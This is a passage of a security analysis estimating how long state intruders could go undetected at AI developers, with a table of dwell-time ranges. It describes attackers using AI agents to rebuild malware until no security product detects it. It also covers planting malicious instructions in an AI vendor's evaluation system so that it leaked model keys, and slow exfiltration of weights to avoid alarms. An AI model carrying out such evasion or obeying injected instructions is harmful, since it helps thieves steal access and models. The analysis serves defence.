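A state can also use more than one team. If three teams worked independently and each was inside the network 24% of the time, at least one would be inside about 56% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because a company that finds one intruder usually starts looking for others, so the teams' chances of being caught aren't independent.

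### Reasons to expect shorter stays at AI developers

None of the values of D come from stays at a frontier AI developer. Developers probably have better security teams than most of the companies measured, and good teams have caught state-backed intruders quickly. Microsoft took six or seven weeks and Cloudflare nine days, both well under the 122-day median. CISA's two simultaneous tests also showed how much depends on the defenders. But short stays are not the norm even for strong teams. F5, which sells security products, apparently had intruders for at least 19 months, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had the same Russian group as Microsoft for at least seven months.

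Government warnings could also help. Outsiders alerted 34% of the victims in Mandiant's 2025 cases, and American agencies have an interest in protecting AI developers. However, an agency can warn a developer only if it first sees the intruder somewhere else. Brianna Rosen's call for classified threat assessments suggests she thinks developers currently get too little of this help.

The third reason is close monitoring. Dwell times were shorter at the companies Sophos already monitored, but most of the attackers there were criminals, so the same may not be true of spies.

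AI developers can see what attackers ask their models to do, a source of warning that hardly any other company has. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The group tried more than a dozen ways to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Anthropic apparently learned of this goal because the group was using Claude through keys it had stolen from Anthropic's customers. An espionage group could avoid such exposure by running an openly available model on its own computers.

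### Reasons to expect longer stays

The attack on thirty AI companies also shows how badly outsiders want unreleased models. If criminals will try a dozen routes to get them, a state with strategic reasons to want the same models would probably commit its best people. A developer should therefore expect an intruder more like UNC5221, the group linked to BRICKSTORM, than the mix of skilled and careless groups behind the published medians for time undetected.

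Developers also change their systems quickly. A company that launches 13 models in 13 months has to keep adding servers, test accounts and internal tools, and some of these will remain after they are no longer needed. Intruders have repeatedly used such leftovers, including a test account at Microsoft, a half-installed load balancer at Velvet Ant's earlier victim and a web shell from an old exercise in one of CISA's tests. Nobody has published comparable evidence about an AI developer's network. Rapid change can also work against intruders, because replacing a server removes whatever they had installed on it.

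The evidence on suppliers is better. The criminals who attacked AI companies began with an AI vendor's automated system for evaluating models. They planted malicious instructions that caused it to reveal the keys it held, including keys to models from several developers. In another case in Anthropic's report, criminals broke into an online software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Kutscher describes the same pattern in Mandiant's 2025 cases, in which attackers stole access tokens from software suppliers and used them to enter customers' systems.

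An intruder who arrives through a supplier is hard to notice because the access looks legitimate. One group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and Anthropic notes that such activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner. Developers share sensitive access with a growing number of outsiders. METR and another firm tested Opus 5.5 before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Such testing benefits safety, but someone has to monitor each additional outside account.

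Published sources disagree about how well ordinary security protects against these intruders. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures", which implies that a developer with good basic security would avoid most of them. Rosen thinks both leading developers fall well short of what they need against China, and Anthropic disputes the assessments that put it at or just below SL3. Part of the disagreement arises because Kutscher is describing all intrusions, most of them by criminals, while Rosen is worried about the few groups that can get past good basic security.

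The arguments for longer stays seem slightly stronger when the intruder is a top state group, mainly because good security teams watch supplier accounts and appliances less well than other areas. But these arguments do not justify assuming that AI developers do much worse than other large technology companies. The figures for technology companies are therefore a sensible starting point, with a wide margin on both sides.

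### How AI is changing attacks

Most of the intrusions whose length has been measured began before AI systems could carry out much of an intrusion themselves. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used AI in this way in September 2025. By September 2026, the company had seen every class of attacker it investigated work this way. It reports that a political activist, several unconnected criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have required many skilled operators.

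More attackers do not necessarily mean longer stays. If lone operators carry out thousands of quick thefts, the overall median dwell time will fall even if spies stay as long as before. Anthropic also selected the cases in its report as the most notable. Kutscher, looking at investigations from 2025, did not consider that year's breaches the direct result of AI. Both accounts can be right, because most of Anthropic's cases are more recent and all of them involve attackers who chose to use its models.

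Anthropic links one of those cases to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group that read Microsoft's email. The group had AI agents test its malware against security products and modify it until none of them detected it. Some of its malware also stopped the victim's computer from receiving security updates that could have enabled it to detect the malware later.

Automatic rebuilding makes the technical traces that security firms publish out of date almost at once. Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", who could once slow an attacker down with each new detection rule. UNC5221 had already achieved much the same by preparing separate malware and domains for each victim, and AI lets more groups do this. AI does less to hide behaviour, such as a storage device contacting an unknown address, which is why Kutscher recommends that defenders look for behaviour.

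AI may also give intruders more places to hide. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had AI search network appliance software for flaws around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also found several previously unknown flaws in a major intrusion-detection product. The organisations it broke into by hand were all in China, so the report on the group does not show it staying hidden in a well-defended foreign company.

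Other techniques help intruders return after they are removed. The activist in Anthropic's report planted malicious code in a victim's backups, so restoring the system from them would have reinfected it. The Russian group used AI to register its own devices in victims' cloud accounts. Either technique could let intruders regain access a few days after they seemed to have been removed.

Most attackers still seem to use AI mainly before they enter a network. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned, about 67% had used AI to write malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move between machines in a network they had entered, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Moving between machines is one of the riskiest parts of a long stay for intruders, so if they do not yet use AI much for this, its effect on dwell times may so far be small. However, the accounts include many criminals, and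 skilled spies may be the least likely to get banned.

AI could also make future dwell-time statistics harder to interpret. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) challenges the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication shows how dangerous they are. Investigators have often also used sophistication as a clue to who was responsible. If a lone criminal can now look like a state group, investigators may misclassify more short criminal intrusions as espionage, which would lower the median dwell time for espionage.

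### How AI is changing defence

Defenders are finding and fixing software flaws faster than in any year before 2026. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone.

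Each fix closes a possible way in, which should lengthen G. Fixes do little to shorten D, because an intruder who already has valid passwords and a backdoor no longer needs the original flaw. The benefit also depends on companies installing the fixes before attackers use the flaws. VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, so if the total number of flaws has doubled, attackers are exploiting about twice as many. Kutscher estimates that in Mandiant's data, exploitation began on average seven days before a fix was available.

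A wave of updates could still expose some existing intruders. Some intrusions have ended when companies replaced a certificate or started monitoring an old machine, and a company urgently updating every appliance has to list them first. But BRICKSTORM routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up, so an update alone may not remove it.

There is little direct evidence that AI shortens dwell time. Mandiant's clients found a larger share of intrusions themselves in 2025 than in 2024, but nothing in the data connects the increase to AI. In a post that also promotes Mandiant's services, Kutscher calls AI-powered defence a "force multiplier" but gives no measurement of its effect.

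There are still good reasons to expect some benefit. At the government organisation that CISA tested, staff missed the real alerts among thousands of false alarms. An AI system could read every alert, look up who owns the affected server and pass on the few alerts that matter. At the federal agency, it could have connected the administrators' suspicions with the quarantined files that nobody had reviewed. AI developers are well placed to build such tools for themselves, and organisations that pass Anthropic's checks can use Mythos 5.2 for security work that Fable's safeguards restrict.

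AI can't analyse logs that an appliance never kept or that a company deleted after 90 days, though. It will therefore probably widen the spread of dwell times, with quicker detection on well-monitored machines and little change on the rest. A careful group would respond by spending more of its time on poorly monitored machines.

### Office systems and model weights

A rival could watch an AI developer for a year without reaching its model weights. The hacker who read OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 did not get into the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Email, chat, documents and code have to be open to hundreds or thousands of employees, many of whom work from laptops. Weights can stay on a few machines, and very few people need to copy them.

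Nearly all the long stays where we know what the intruders accessed involved office systems and code. Such material can reveal a lot. The Russian group in Anthropic's report copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. After several days of analysis, it had worked out the product's design, parts and suppliers, and details of a product the company had not announced. The group also used AI to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The need to sort data used to limit what a spy could learn from a large theft, so a stay of the same length is probably worth more to a rival now than it was to APT1.

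Dwell time hardly matters if a thief needs only hours, because a developer that takes 14 days to notice is no safer from that thief than one that takes 400. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) quotes Anthropic on "breaches completed in two to three hours". In one case, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

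For a single theft of weights, the objection is largely right. A stolen model remains useful after its maker launches a better one, and whoever holds a copy can try to remove its safeguards. A developer worried mainly about this should focus on prevention and on alarms fast enough to stop a transfer within minutes. Shortening dwell time from a year to a month would do little to reduce this risk.

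The objection is weaker for a rival that wants to keep up. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days and Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after another 69. A thief who stole a copy of Fable 5 on its launch day and left would have been two versions behind five months later. The thief also couldn't have learned from the copy how Anthropic made the later versions, while a spy who kept reading the company's code and research messages might have.

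A long stay can also make it possible to steal weights. Criminals who finish in three hours usually take whatever they find, but an intruder after weights may need months to learn which machines hold them, who can open them and what would set off an alarm. The transfer may also be slow. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's weights take up two terabytes. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could send them out in about 27 minutes, but a developer would have a good chance of noticing so much traffic. An intruder who sent only 20 gigabytes a day to avoid attention would need 100 days, so catching the intruder within a month would keep about 70% of the file from leaving.

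### A range for office systems

The published evidence supports a rough range for how long a capable state group could go undetected after getting into a developer's office systems or code, but not for the machines that hold the model weights, because there is no public measurement of how long intruders have stayed on such machines.

For the low end, suppose the developer typically detects intruders about as quickly as Microsoft did, so the median stay is 48 days. If stays vary as much as in the earlier illustration, the mean is about 90 days. For the high end, suppose Mandiant's 122-day median is accurate for the intrusions defenders find, but they never find a third of all intrusions. The true median would then be about 260 days and the mean about 480. At Anthropic's recent pace, a 90-day stay would cover about three model launches, and a 480-day stay about 16.

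| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Median stay | 48 days | 260 days |
| Mean stay | 90 days | 480 days |
| Model launches in a mean stay | 3 | 16 |
| Share of time inside, gap of 90 days | 50% | 84% |
| Share of time inside, gap of 730 days | 11% | 40% |
| Share of time inside, gap of 1,825 days | 5% | 21% |

These figures are means, and individual intrusions could last much longer or shorter. A careless intruder might be caught within days, while one on a forgotten network appliance might go unnoticed for years. AI could raise or lower either end of the range, but the evidence so far does not show which, so the range includes no adjustment for AI.

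With a two-year gap between stays, a rival that kept trying would be inside the network between 11% and 40% of the time. This result depends more on the length of the gap than on anything else. If the rival got back in after three months on average, even the low estimate would rise to half of the time. If it needed five years, even the high estimate would fall to about a fifth. Response firms could help narrow the range by publishing how often, and how soon, they find the same group back in a network they had cleaned.
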